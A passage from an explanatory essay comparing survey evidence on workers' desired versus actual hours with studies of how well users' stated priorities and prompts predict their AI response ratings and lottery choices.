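The German results depend heavily on whether desired hours are compared with usual or contracted hours. Rengers reports that 17.2 million employees in the 2015 panel wanted fewer hours than they usually worked, but only 8.2 million wanted fewer than their contract required. The number who wanted more hours was 4.6 million compared with usual hours and 6.8 million compared with contracted hours. Respondents may also have different baselines in mind when they answer. Holst and Bringmann suggest that those who want shorter hours may be thinking of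 dropping their overtime, while those who want longer hours may be thinking of a new contract.

The order of the questions may affect the baseline too. Panel respondents report their contractual hours first and their usual hours second. Rengers suggests that this leads some people to overstate their usual hours, because it seems admirable to work more than the contract requires. Full-time workers reported 43.4 hours in the panel and 41.5 in the microcensus, though nobody has shown that the question order causes the difference. If the panel figure is about two hours too high, the average gap for German full-time workers is closer to three hours than five.

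Until 2017 people had to answer the microcensus question about longer hours but could skip the one about shorter hours. In 2014 about 10% of those who reached the question about shorter hours gave no answer, and the statisticians counted them as content with their hours. Holst and Bringmann calculated that if everyone who skipped a question had wanted the change it asked about, the share of workers who wanted different hours would rise from 9.6% to 20.5%, and most of them would want fewer hours. Even under this extreme assumption, the microcensus figure is far below the panel's.

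Mentioning pay can also change people's answers. In 2008 the statisticians added the phrase "with a corresponding increase in earnings" to the microcensus question about longer hours, and the share of workers who wanted longer hours rose from 8.5% to 13.7%. Rengers believes the phrase encouraged people to say yes. There is no similar test for shorter hours, because that question was new in 2008 and mentioned lower earnings from the start.

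People may not take a change in income into account even when the question mentions it. The question in the 2013 survey of parents mentioned that their income would change, and 730 people still said they would like shorter hours. When interviewers asked what stopped them, 40% gave financial reasons. In 2010, when people could answer in their own words, some said "I need the money" or that they still had a loan to pay off. People who need the pay from those hours do not want to work less if it means earning less, at least for now.

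Holst and Bringmann suggest that these parents may have missed or misunderstood the words about income, or may have been thinking of a time when the loan was paid off. Some may have hoped for a better-paid job with shorter hours. Education made no clear difference. If everyone who gave financial reasons was actually content with their hours, and such people were equally common in the panel, the share of panel workers who wanted different hours would fall from 62% to 42%.

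### What happens when the price is specific

In American surveys, people's answers depend heavily on the size of the pay cut they are asked to accept. Golden and Gebreselassie list estimates, ranging from 6% to 52%, of how many people want to work less. In a 2006 survey of 600 mothers in full-time jobs, 52% said they would take a pay cut to spend more time with their children, but only 10% would accept a cut of 10% or more.

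In a 1998 survey, half of respondents would accept a 10% pay cut for a four-day week, but only 17% would accept a 20% cut. A 1994 survey found almost the same result, 51% and 19%. The 10% cut is a good deal because hourly pay rises by 12.5%. With a 20% cut, the worker loses exactly the pay for the day off, which is the trade used to define desired hours. The results suggest that about a third of people would take the day off for a 10% cut but not for a 20% cut. A question that mentioned only "a pay cut" would not distinguish this group from everyone else.

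How the trade is described still matters when the pay cut is the same. In another survey, from 1997, 28% of workers said they would give up a day's pay to work one fewer day each week. For someone who works five days, that means a four-day week with a 20% pay cut. The surveys had different samples, so wording may not be the only reason for the higher figure, but losing "a day's pay" may sound fairer than losing a fifth of one's income.

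Golden and Gebreselassie think the American supplements probably underestimate how many people want shorter hours. People may expect that working less would mean losing benefits such as health insurance, or doing the same work in less time. If so, some of those who chose to keep their hours were rejecting a worse deal than the one the question described.

### Stated priorities in AI feedback

AI developers also ask people what they want, in surveys, settings pages and custom instructions. These questions tend to be about broad qualities, such as accuracy or creativity. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested how well people's answers match the AI responses they reward.

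Chen and colleagues used PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how important it was to them that an AI system's responses had various qualities. The analysis covers seven of these: factuality, helpfulness, fluency, safety, creativity, a range of viewpoints, and fit with the participant's own values. Each participant then had up to seven conversations. At the start of each conversation, up to four AI models answered the same message, and the participant scored every response from 1 to 100. The analysis includes 1,396 participants and 29,347 scored responses from 21 models.

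Because participants scored several responses to the same message, Chen and colleagues could estimate how much each feature of a response added to its score. Length was more strongly linked to the score than any other feature they measured, although the survey had not asked about it. A response one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher, after allowing for other features and for which model wrote it. Lists and headings added about 2 points, and refusals or reminders that the system was an AI subtracted about 2.

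The main test was whether people who said they cared more about a quality also rewarded it more. The answer depended on which of three measures of the quality the researchers used.

| Measure of a quality such as factuality | Average extra weight for a higher stated priority |
|---|---|
| One text feature, such as how many numbers and capitalised words a response has | 0.00 points |
| A mix of twelve text features, chosen to predict how participants perceive the quality | 0.33 points |
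| How other participants perceived the model that wrote the response | 0.85 points |

The result for single text features was indistinguishable from zero. But people who prioritized factuality gave higher scores to models that other participants found factual. Models that seem good in one way tend to seem good in others, so Chen and colleagues checked whether these people were just scoring better models higher. When they paired each priority with other people's perceptions of a different quality, the link disappeared.

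Counting capitalised words is probably a poor way to measure what people mean by "factual", but a researcher with only that measure might have concluded that people don't know what they want. Part of the difference between the two measures may arise because perceptions averaged over many people contain less noise than a feature of a single response.

### What people asked for in their own words

Participants could also write comments after each conversation. About 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed responses, and 7% asked for shorter ones. Both figures are probably too low, because the researchers' automatic rules caught only about a fifth of such requests.

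People who had asked for shorter responses in other conversations gave length less weight when they scored responses, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more. This held when Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations, so people were not just explaining scores they had already given. But the relative importance people gave to the seven broad qualities added no detectable information about how much they valued length.

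Neither kind of statement helped much in predicting which responses a particular person would prefer. A model that treated everyone alike put 65.8% of pairs of responses in the right order. The best personal information, including earlier requests about length, raised this by only 0.13 percentage points, or about one more pair in a thousand. A better general model with no personal information raised it by 1.11 points. The researchers tried four ways of using the importance ratings, and none brought a detectable gain.

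People differed in how they weighed length. If the estimated weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses when everything else is equal. But the typical participant had only six conversations, too few to reliably identify that 9%. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights from each half, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated.

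The responses were also short by current standards, with a median of 57 words. Someone who wants more detail than that may still find 800 words too long, just as someone working 20 hours a week may want more hours but not 60. The link between length and high scores is not a reason for developers to make today's longer responses even longer.

### Asking about a trade-off

The German surveys and PRISM both suggest asking about a concrete trade-off and stating what the person would have to give up. PRISM's importance ratings didn't require participants to give anything up, so they could say that everything mattered, and many came close. The average rating was 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factuality and 87 for fluency, and 33 people gave all seven qualities the same number. Asking workers to rate the importance of money and free time would have the same weakness, because most would rate both highly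 and an employer would still not know whether they wanted a shorter week.

A developer could instead ask whether a user would read 200 words rather than 60 to learn about the exceptions to a rule. Asking other users about 100 or 400 words would show how demand for the exceptions falls as the answer gets longer, just as the questions about the four-day week showed how demand falls as the trade-off gets worse. To make sure that people notice the extra reading, the developer could follow advice from a German test with ten people. Tobsch and colleagues report that the testers recommended putting the trade-off at the end of the question and stating that shorter hours mean lower income and longer hours mean higher income.

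Nobody has yet shown that questions like these would predict AI users' preferences much better. In PRISM, the useful requests about length came from people who had just read several responses, so those requests may be better informed than answers on a settings page. Chen and colleagues recommend direct questions about length as promising, but PRISM did not include any.

Working hours are also easier to ask about than response length. A worker usually has one schedule, and the wage puts a price on each hour, whereas the best length for an AI response changes from one request to the next. PRISM participants gave length more weight when they had written a long message or were discussing a controversial topic. A user who asks for short answers in a settings page may be thinking of quick factual questions and still want a full explanation of a medical result. Asking about particular kinds of task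 should therefore work better than asking one question about responses in general.

The German researchers learned about the filter question only because two surveys happened to merge. A developer could test for the same effect by asking a random half of its users whether they want to change the length of the model's answers, and the other half how long they want the answers to be. PRISM's organisers randomised the order of the importance questions, and the order changed the average ratings by at most 1.4 points out of 100. That small effect is reassuring, but they did not test adding or removing a filter question, which produced the largest changes in Germany.

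## Whether stated wishes predict later choices

Small changes in wording alter people's answers so much that the answers may not describe what they really want. Economists can check by comparing this year's gap between desired and actual hours with the change in hours worked the next year. If desired hours carry information about what workers want, and workers have some say over their schedules, the gap should help predict the change.

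A fair test has to compare people who work the same hours now. Someone with a 60-hour week will probably work less next year whatever hours they say they want, because such long weeks are unusual and often don't last. Suppose instead that two women both work 30 hours a week, and one is content while the other wants to work 24. If women like the second tend to work less a year later than women like the first, their stated wishes help predict their later hours better than their current hours alone.

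### The Dutch test

In *Testing the predictive value of subjective labour supply data*, Euwals, Melenberg and van Soest (1998) tested whether desired hours predict later choices, using a survey that followed the same Dutch workers from year to year. Desired hours helped to explain what women did next, but the evidence for men was mixed. Euwals (2000) explains in *Female Labour Supply, Flexibility of Working Hours, and Job Mobility* that the number of hours women said they wanted improved the forecast even when the researchers already knew whether the women wanted more or less work.

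Many economists had expected survey answers about people's wishes to be worthless. American surveys had asked about buying intentions since the 1940s, and in 1964 the economist Juster concluded that the answers had little predictive power. According to Euwals, such criticism led economists to rely on behaviour alone.

The Dutch question had a filter, like the one in the German microcensus. Only people who said they weren't satisfied with their hours then said how many they wanted. In the years studied, the question didn't mention pay. People who get past a filter may be the most likely to act, so the result doesn't show that answers to an unfiltered question would predict later choices as well.

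The weak result for men may be due to the jobs available to them rather than to unreliable answers. Dutch women's hours were spread fairly evenly, and about half of employed women worked part-time, but men's hours were bunched at the standard full-time week. A man who wanted 32 hours had few such jobs to move to. British data fit this explanation. *Actual and Preferred Working Hours* (2001) found that both men and women adjusted their hours in line with their stated wishes, particularly people who changed jobs and men who worked part-time.

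### How much of the gap closes

A partial-adjustment model measures how quickly people get the hours they want. In its simplest form it is

h(t+1) − h(t) = a + θ × [d(t) − h(t)] + e

Here h is actual hours, d is desired hours, t is the year, a is a change common to everyone and e is everything the model leaves out. The term in square brackets is the hours gap, and θ is the share of it that closes in a year. If θ is zero, the gap doesn't help predict changes in hours, while a θ of one means that people on average have the hours they asked for a year later.

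In a revised version of the Dutch study, Euwals (2000) estimated separate rates for women who stayed in their jobs and women who changed jobs. Hours did not change in about half of the 1,877 observations, so the rates apply only to women whose hours changed.

| | Wanted longer hours | Wanted shorter hours |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in the same job | 34% | 21% |
| Changed jobs | 72% | 64% |

A woman who wanted eight more hours would gain about 2.7 of them if she stayed and 5.8 if she moved. But the rates depend on the model. In the earlier version, which used one equation for everyone, the rate was about 14% for all stayers and about 30% for movers who wanted shorter hours.

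These rates also miss some women who acted on their wishes. Women who wanted much shorter hours were more likely to stop working altogether. A woman who worked 32 hours, wanted 20 and then gave up her job would not count as having moved towards her wish, though her answer had been a good indication that she would leave.

Euwals allowed for inaccurate reports by modelling a woman's stated desired hours as a weighted average of the hours she truly wants and the hours she currently works, plus an error. The estimated weight on her true wish was only about 0.25. Ignoring the error, a woman who works 32 hours and truly wants 24 would say she wants 30. Part of this pull towards current hours may be anchoring, a tendency to start from a familiar number and adjust too little. But actual hours also partly reflect preferences, as Euwals acknowledges, so the weight does not measure anchoring alone.

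The model separates true wishes from reported ones by assuming that a woman's children and her husband's characteristics affect her future hours only by changing what she wants. This is doubtful if employers treat mothers differently. An employer who expects a mother to want part-time work may offer her nothing else, and the model's estimate of her preference would then reflect the employer's assumption instead.

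### How reporting errors create a false forecast

Mistakes in reported hours can make wishes seem to predict changes that never happened. Suppose a man works 40 hours a week every year and wants to work 40. One year, after a busy month, he tells the survey he works 44, so he appears to want four fewer hours. The next year he correctly reports 40, and his hours appear to have fallen by four, as he seemed to want.

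The error enters the equation twice. It is part of h(t), which the researcher subtracts from desired hours to get the gap and from next year's hours to get the change. An overstatement therefore makes both too low by the same amount. If nobody's true hours ever change and the errors are unrelated to the true gaps and to one another, the estimate of θ will be

variance of the errors / (variance of the true gaps + variance of the errors)

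If the true gaps have a standard deviation of six hours and the errors have a standard deviation of three hours, the researcher would conclude that workers close 9/(36 + 9), or 0.2, of the gap each year, when they actually close none of it.

Comparing only people who report the same hours doesn't solve the problem. Among those who say they work 44 hours, the people who want 40 are more likely than the others to actually work 40 and to have reported 44 by mistake.

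The Dutch filter gives some protection against reporting errors, because researchers set the gap to zero for anyone who is satisfied, even if they misreport their hours. The German panel has no such filter, so these errors are a greater danger there. Euwals (2005), in *The predictive value of subjective labour supply data*, therefore used a partial-adjustment model that allows for measurement error, and still found that desired hours had predictive power in the German panel between 1988 and 1995. This makes careless reporting a much less likely explanation for the forecasts.

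### People who move often overshoot

An average rate of adjustment does not show how many people end up with the hours they want. If half of all workers keep the same hours and the other half change theirs by twice as much as they wanted, the average rate is 100%, but nobody works the hours they wanted.

In *Work Hour Mismatch and Job Mobility*, Knaus and Otterbach (2016) counted how often gaps closed, using 96,510 observations on 18,264 employees aged 20 to 59 from the German panel for 1997 to 2012. They treated anyone within 2.5 hours of their desired week as content and looked at everyone else again a year later. They compared people who changed jobs with similar people who stayed. The two groups started with about the same actual hours and gap, and were similar in wages, job satisfaction, family situation and much else.

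| A year later | Change in actual hours | Change in desired hours | Now content | Now has the opposite problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underworked men, moved | +8.5 | −2.6 | 38% | 33% |
| Underworked men, stayed | +4.3 | −3.6 | 37% | 21% |
| Underworked women, moved | +9.1 | −0.6 | 38% | 27% |
| Underworked women, stayed | +2.6 | −2.6 | 26% | 13% |
| Overworked men, moved | −2.8 | +1.1 | 27% | 6% |
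| Overworked men, stayed | −1.4 | +1.2 | 23% | 4% |
| Overworked women, moved | −3.6 | +1.4 | 30% | 12% |
| Overworked women, stayed | −1.4 | +1.4 | 25% | 5% |

In every group, people's actual hours moved in the direction they had asked for, and the hours of those who changed jobs moved nearly twice as far or more compared with those who stayed. Some of the movement among stayers may be reporting error. But movers and stayers began with the same reported gap between actual and wanted hours, so error should affect both groups about equally, and the difference between them is better evidence than either figure alone.

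Underworked men who changed jobs had wanted an average of 11.1 more hours, and on average they closed the whole gap. Yet only 38% of them were content with their hours a year later, barely more than among those who stayed in their jobs, because a third now worked longer than they wanted. The men's hours were no shorter after another year, which suggests they weren't working long hours only while they learned the job.

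Gaps can also close because people change how many hours they say they want. Underworked women who stayed in their jobs gained 2.6 hours and lowered their desired hours by the same amount. The drop in desired hours doesn't count toward the accuracy of a forecast of actual hours. Some of that drop may not be a real change of mind, since a person who overstates their desired hours one year will usually give a lower figure the next.

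The low success rates don't appear to come from people who lost their jobs and had to take whatever they could find. Overworked men who quit were not significantly more likely to be content than similar men who stayed, while those who changed jobs for external reasons were 8.5 percentage points more likely to be. Many people probably quit for better pay or a better boss and accept the hours that come with the new job.

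Stated wishes seem to predict later choices better over a longer period. *The Working Time Wishes of Dependent Employees* (Schäfer, 2018) followed German part-timers who wanted to work full-time. Almost half were doing so within three years. Of the rest, only 46% still wanted to, which left about 22% of the original group with an unmet wish. A researcher who checked after one year would have counted many of these wishes as failed forecasts.

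### Real offers on German railways

Forecasts of workers' choices would be easier to judge if employers let workers choose between more pay and more time off. Some German railway employees have had this choice since January 2018. The railway union EVG (2017) told members that they could take part of their pay settlement as 2.6% more money, six extra days of leave a year or a working week one hour shorter. According to EVG (2025), employees can change their choice, and the employer has to comply.

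Employees who take the shorter week lose pay almost exactly in proportion to hours, as in the definition of desired hours, because one hour is 2.6% of a 39-hour week. Taking the offer shows that they value an hour of free time at least as much as an hour's wage. But the offer was easier to accept than an ordinary pay cut, because employees gave up part of a rise and their pay did not have to fall.

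The train drivers' union GDL (2025) reports from experience that nearly 100% of its members take the extra leave. This looks like strong confirmation of the German panel survey, in which most full-time employees want shorter hours.

At the railways that compete with the state-owned Deutsche Bahn, GDL members who choose six more days of leave work about one more hour each week. Six days off in a 39-hour week come to 46.8 hours, and an extra hour in each of the roughly 46 working weeks in a year adds back about 46. These employees work almost the same number of hours a year for the same pay, so their choice shows that they like to take their free time in whole days, but it shows almost nothing about whether they want to work less.

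What EVG's members say also depends on whether the union asks about broad priorities or particular options. EVG (2024) reported that higher pay mattered more than shorter hours to the 35,000 members who answered a quick survey in December 2024. The same members strongly supported keeping the right to choose up to 12 extra days of leave. These answers are compatible because someone can put pay first in general and still think a particular day off is worth giving up some pay.

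Even a complete record of these choices might not show what employees want. The 2017 notice specified what employees would receive if they missed the deadline, so the total for that option may include people who never chose. Other agreements limit who can choose. Under EVG's *Tarifabschluss 6,1% mehr* (2024), employees can swap part of a yearly bonus for two days off only if they work rotating shifts, have children under 12 or care for a relative. Low take-up across the whole workforce would partly reflect these eligibility rules.

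The menus are also narrow. In *Der Juni ist Wahlmonat* (2026), the union EVG tells members they can choose a week of 38, 39 or 40 hours, with pay adjusted to match. An employee who would like 33 hours and one who would like 38 will both pick 38. The choice can confirm the direction of a survey answer but not a gap of five hours. A better test would match each employee's earlier answer about desired hours with the option they later picked, which is impossible with totals from separate surveys.

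### Predicting choices between lotteries

An AI agent that makes decisions for a person also has to forecast what that person would choose. The person can describe what they want in a written prompt or let the agent see their past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tests which works better.

The researchers recruited American adults online and analysed results from 267 of them, after excluding people who wrote uninformative prompts or pasted in text. Each person first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries, which are gambles with stated prizes and chances. The screen also showed each lottery's average payment and other summary figures. Two of the choices were easy, five were hard and six tested for well-known inconsistencies in how people treat risk. People then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them, while they could still see their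 earlier choices. Finally, they made 13 new, similar choices.

The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had to predict people's new choices. People had a reason to take every stage seriously, because their bonus came from one lottery that either they or an agent working from their choices or prompt had picked. They did not know that the researchers would use their new choices to score the agents, so they had no reason to choose consistently just to make an agent look good.

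| What the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Agents given a person's choices did better than agents given the person's prompt by a statistically clear but small margin, less than half a question out of 13. An agent given neither got about eight and a half right, because most people agree on some of the lotteries. The prompt raised accuracy by six percentage points over that baseline, and the choices raised it by nine.

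Two choices were enough to match the prompt if they were hard or came from the questions about inconsistencies. Two easy choices were not enough, because almost everyone would make the same ones. Similarly, we learn little about a worker's ideal hours from their preference for a 40-hour job over no job. Ellis and Huang also fitted a standard economic model to each person's 13 choices, with one number for their attitude to risk and a logit formula for their errors. It predicted 75% of the new choices, statistically indistinguishable from the agent's 74%.

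The AI-written prompts suggest that the problem is what people write, since text can carry nearly all the useful information. These prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the human ones, and referred much more often to expected value. But the AI wrote them from the person's choices, so they summarise behaviour and do not show that people could describe themselves as well if they tried harder. The result also depends on which AI writes the prompts. When the researchers repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its prompts did no better than people's own.

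Choices gave the better forecast for 46% of people and the prompt for 28%, while the rest tied. The difference was largest among people whose choices broke the rules of expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk. Many people, for example, prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair divides both chances in the first by four, so the theory implies that the preference should stay the same. For each reversal of this general kind in a person's first 13 choices, forecasts from the prompt were 4.1 percentage points less accurate and forecasts from the choices were 2.6 points less accurate. For people with no reversals, the two methods did about equally well. Someone whose attitude to a risk depends on its size may find that harder to put into words than someone who follows a simple rule.

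People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Before making the new choices, each person picked one of the two agents to act for them. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56% picked the better one, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Most picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was that their expectations were inaccurate. An AI company that let users decide whether to rely on instructions or past behaviour could not assume they would decide well.

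When an agent had both kinds of information and they pointed to different choices, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed it 49% of the time. Two companies' agents could therefore make different decisions for the same person from the same records.

### When later choices are a fair test

All these studies test whether a stated wish predicts a later choice. Using the later choice as the criterion assumes that the choice shows what the person wants.

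For the lotteries, the assumption is reasonable. Both options were always available, no employer had a say, and the person who chose could receive the money. But the comparison slightly favours past choices, because they share the new choices' format and any habits that go with it. Suppose a person writes that they want the highest average payment, but large prizes tempt them whenever a lottery is complicated. An agent that has seen their choices will learn to pick large prizes and will score well, while an agent that follows their statement will lose a point each time it picks the higher average. If the temptation is a mistake, the second agent may serve the person better. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when their statements and choices diverge, for example because they are impatient.

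The assumption is much worse for working hours. Suppose 100 people work 40 hours, all of them want 32, and only ten get permission to change during the year. If a researcher scores forecasts as in the lottery study, predicting the same hours as last year is right for 90 people, while predicting the hours they said they wanted is right for ten. All 100 people told the truth, but the forecasts based on their wishes mostly fail because employers rarely agree to the change.

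A successful forecast is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one. Once researchers have ruled out reporting errors, meaningless answers are unlikely to predict who later works less, though some people may report a schedule change they already expect as a wish. A failed forecast could mean that the answer was meaningless, that the person changed their mind or that they were not free to act. To tell these apart, researchers need to see what happens when a constraint loosens. When Dutch women changed jobs, their hours moved two to three times as far towards their stated wishes as when they stayed, which suggests that many of those who stayed had real wishes they could not act on.

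The evidence on overworked Germans is harder to interpret. Most were still overworked after changing jobs. Nearly all employers offering similar work may want long weeks, or many of these people may have cared less about shorter hours than their answers to an unfiltered question implied. Checking whether they later became more satisfied would help, but satisfaction is a disputed criterion too.

AI developers run into the same problem if they judge users' instructions by how well those instructions predict which responses users pick. A user who asks for short answers and then sees two long ones can't pick a short one, so the instruction will look like a poor predictor. A developer could score instructions only on pairs that differ in the quality the user asked for. Such pairs are easier to arrange than a shorter working week, because the developer generates both responses.

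An employer's rules can also mislead an AI agent about what a user wants. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. The agent might have avoided this by learning from past bookings that the traveller always pays a little more to avoid a long wait. But if the traveller's company paid for those trips and allowed only the cheapest fares, the agent would learn from them to choose the long layover again, even for a family holiday.

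## How wants change with experience

The gap between the hours people work and the hours they want can close because they change how many hours they want, and a forecast of next year's hours misses this. Suppose a woman works 30 hours a week and wants 40. A year later she works 34 and wants 36. Her gap has shrunk from ten hours to two because she works four more hours and wants four fewer.

### Which side moves

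Surveys that interview the same people every year can separate the two, because

change in gap = change in desired hours − change in actual hours

Knaus and Otterbach credit two sociologists, Reynolds and Aletraris, with drawing attention to desired hours. In Australian data, Reynolds and Aletraris found that changes in desired hours did more to close gaps than changes in actual hours. Later years of the same household survey show a similar pattern. Of 2,041 workers who had a gap in 2009, 782 no longer had one in 2010. About 45% of those 782 had mainly changed the hours they wanted, and about a third had mainly changed the hours they worked. The rest had done some of each.

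Knaus and Otterbach's German figures, which compare people who changed jobs with similar people who stayed, allow the same kind of split.

| Group | Share of the average gap that closed in a year | Part of that due to desired hours |
|---|---|---|
| Underworked men, stayed | 71% | 46% |
| Underworked men, moved | 100% | 24% |
| Underworked women, stayed | 45% | 50% |
| Underworked women, moved | 85% | 6% |
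| Overworked men, stayed | 25% | 46% |
| Overworked men, moved | 38% | 28% |
| Overworked women, stayed | 29% | 49% |
| Overworked women, moved | 52% | 28% |

Among people who stayed in their jobs, nearly half of the narrowing of the gap between actual and desired hours came from changes in desired hours, whether they had wanted more hours or fewer. Overworked stayers raised their desired hours by about as much as overworked people who changed jobs (movers). Changes in desired hours made up a larger share of the narrowing for these stayers only because their actual hours changed less, so the larger share doesn't show that people who are stuck give up. The underworked fit that idea better, since stayers lowered their desired hours by more than movers did.

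The table probably overstates how much people adapt. The gap between actual and desired hours had widened in these groups the year before, so some people may just have returned to the hours they usually want.

The evidence is cleaner when workers did not choose the change in their hours. Knaus and Otterbach describe a study by Loog, Dohmen and Vendrik of German civil servants and other public employees whose standard week changed. When the week became shorter, the hours people wanted soon fell too. When it became longer, the hours they wanted rose only slightly. If people just repeated their current hours to the interviewer, or came to accept whatever they were given, the hours they said they wanted should have changed about as much in both cases.

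Much research records only whether a gap closed. Weber and Zimmert of the IAB, Germany's Institute for Employment Research, used German panel data from 1985 to 2016 to study who closes a gap. Underworked women with no formal childcare for their youngest child had about half the odds of closing their gap compared with similar women who had full-time childcare, which looks like a constraint on hours. But overworked men with a child under seven had 63% higher odds of closing their gap than childless men. Some of these fathers may have cut their hours, and others may have come to want their long hours because the family needed the money. The IAB analysis counts both as closing the gap.

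### Learning, resignation and changed values

Suppose a woman works 40 hours and tells a survey she wants 32. Two years later she still works 40 but says she wants 40, so her hours gap has gone from −8 to zero. Several explanations fit this change. She may have learned something, for example that she spends her days off doing housework and would rather have the pay. She may have resigned herself to 40 hours after asking for fewer twice and being refused. Or her values may have changed, because she has come to care about the work itself.

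Her circumstances may also have changed while her values stayed the same. Drago, Wooden and Black found in *Who wants flexibility?* that the hours Australian women want fall sharply with pregnancy and the arrival of children, then return towards their usual level as the children start school. Women's desired hours also rise after a separation and fall after a divorce, while men's do the opposite. A developer or employer who relied on an answer from before the birth would be using information that was accurate then but is now outdated.

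Other evidence could help to explain the woman's new answer.

| Evidence | If she learned | If she is resigned | If her values changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her ideal hours, ignoring what is available | 40 | 32 | 40 |
| An offer of 32 hours at the same hourly pay | Declines | Accepts | Declines |
| What came before the change | Experience of the hours or the free time | Refusals or a failed job search | New commitments or interests |
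| Her view of her earlier answer | It was a mistake | It was right | It was right at the time |

Some surveys, such as the American National Study of the Changing Workforce, already ask the question in the first row, which is how many hours people would ideally work if they could do what they wanted. Work in Progress' *Figuring out What Workers Want* (2012) argues that this wording encourages people to think past their present constraints, whereas other questions measure which of their current options they prefer. If a panel survey asked both questions every year, researchers could look for people whose practical answer had moved towards their actual hours while their ideal had not.

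Offering people shorter hours is a better test than asking about their ideal hours, because someone who has long given up on working less may also stop thinking of it as ideal. The offer has to be believable, since a worker who suspects that anyone on 32 hours will miss the next promotion may decline even if they want the extra free time.

Workers do not always resign themselves to their hours. *Working More Than Desired* (Baum and Mitchell, 2026) found in Australian data for 2020 to 2023 that people with little flexibility in their working times were more likely than those with very flexible times to work at least five hours more than they wanted. If resignation were universal, workers with little control over their schedules should have learned to be content with them. Workers in some countries may also have less to be resigned about. The Rockwool Foundation's *Do preferences impact behavior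 and wellbeing?* concludes from Danish data that many people in Denmark can work the hours they wish.

Learning is the hardest to distinguish from a change of values, because the woman declines the shorter week in both cases. Knowing what she had expected from it would help. If she had expected to spend Fridays with friends but spent them cleaning, she learned that the day off was worth less than she had thought. If Fridays went as she expected and she no longer cared for them, something other than her knowledge of them had changed.

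### Six months with 10% less work and pay

In 1985 a large American manufacturer with a no-layoffs policy ran short of orders and put nearly all its employees on 90% of their hours for 90% of their pay, from August to the end of the year. This was almost exactly the trade in the definition of desired hours, except that the employees had not chosen it. Fuchs and Jacobsen (1986), in *Employee Response to Compulsory Short-Time Work*, surveyed three of the company's Californian divisions the following April and analysed 1,523 replies.

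About 49% of employees said the unpaid days off had affected them positively, 22% said negatively, and 29% were neutral. Married women were the most likely to report a positive effect (57%) and married men the least likely (41%). Women whose husbands earned more were more positive, which is consistent with the lost pay mattering less to them.

How employees spent their time off was one of the strongest predictors of what they thought of it. On average, they spent 45% of it on leisure, 12% on unpaid work for the company, and 43% on other work, mostly chores, errands and childcare. Managers spent a quarter of their time off on unpaid work for the company. One manager, who reported working 60 to 70 hours a week during the programme, wrote that "telling me I should take a day off was ridiculous". Among married employees with otherwise similar characteristics, someone who spent all their time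 off on other work was 40 percentage points less likely to be positive about it than someone who spent it all on leisure.

People could learn this only by trying a shorter week. An employee who asks for four hours off may imagine four hours of leisure, and a survey of desired hours would not show whether they do. But the link could also run the other way, since people who resented losing the pay may have been more inclined to fill the day with useful work.

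Half the workforce reacted well to the cut in pay and hours, but they did not necessarily prefer it to their old schedule. Some employees wrote that they were grateful the company had avoided layoffs. Others did prefer the shorter week itself. One wrote, "The time off meant more to me than the pay for one day". Fuchs and Jacobsen could not say how many employees belonged to each group.

The pay cut was also smaller than it looked. California paid unemployment benefit for the days off, up to 32 dollars a day for people who had earned more than 5,533 dollars in their best quarter. Someone just above that line earned about 85 dollars a day, so the benefit could replace more than a third of the lost pay, reducing a 10% cut to about 6%. The company's personnel managers estimated that over three-quarters of the workforce received it.

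The survey does not show that anyone's wants changed, because nobody had asked these employees beforehand how many hours they wanted. It asked separately about August and December, and most people gave very similar answers for both, which suggests that opinions settled early. But people reported both months from memory in April, and may have projected one opinion onto the whole period.

Fuchs and Jacobsen also cite two earlier surveys that suggest learning. In 1980, 19% of 953 workers asked about a hypothetical choice said they would prefer layoffs to shorter hours for everyone. Among about 450 Californians who had been through a programme of shorter hours, only 5% opposed using it again. This is weak evidence because the surveys asked different people different questions, and people who keep their jobs under a programme have an obvious reason to like it.

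In 2025, Fan, Schor and colleagues published results from six-month trials of a four-day week with 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries. Employees had less burnout, higher job satisfaction and better health after the trials than before, while 12 comparison companies showed no such pattern. But employees kept their full pay, and anyone who values an extra day off should welcome one on those terms, so the trials do not measure how much pay workers would give up for the time. An employer could find out by ending such a trial with a choice between five days at the old pay and four days at 80% of it, and offering the same choice to employees who had not taken part.

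### When raters change their answers

Developers usually collect a rater's choices once and treat them as fixed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by asking people the same questions more than once over up to two weeks. Participants read about two hypothetical kidney patients and chose which should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past drinking and violent crimes.

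Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them came up twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the positions of the patients shuffled so that people would not recognise them. The researchers recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when nearly all the facts favoured one patient, and less so when some facts favoured each. If a rater gives the less usual answer to a question 20% of the time, a model that predicts a single answer can be right at most 80% of the time.

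Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, to see whether the weight people gave to different facts had shifted. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less. The researchers then split participants at the median, once by how steady their answers were and once by how steady their models were, and 153 people fell in the unstable half both times. This figure does not show how common instability is, because a median split classes half the participants as unstable however steady they are.

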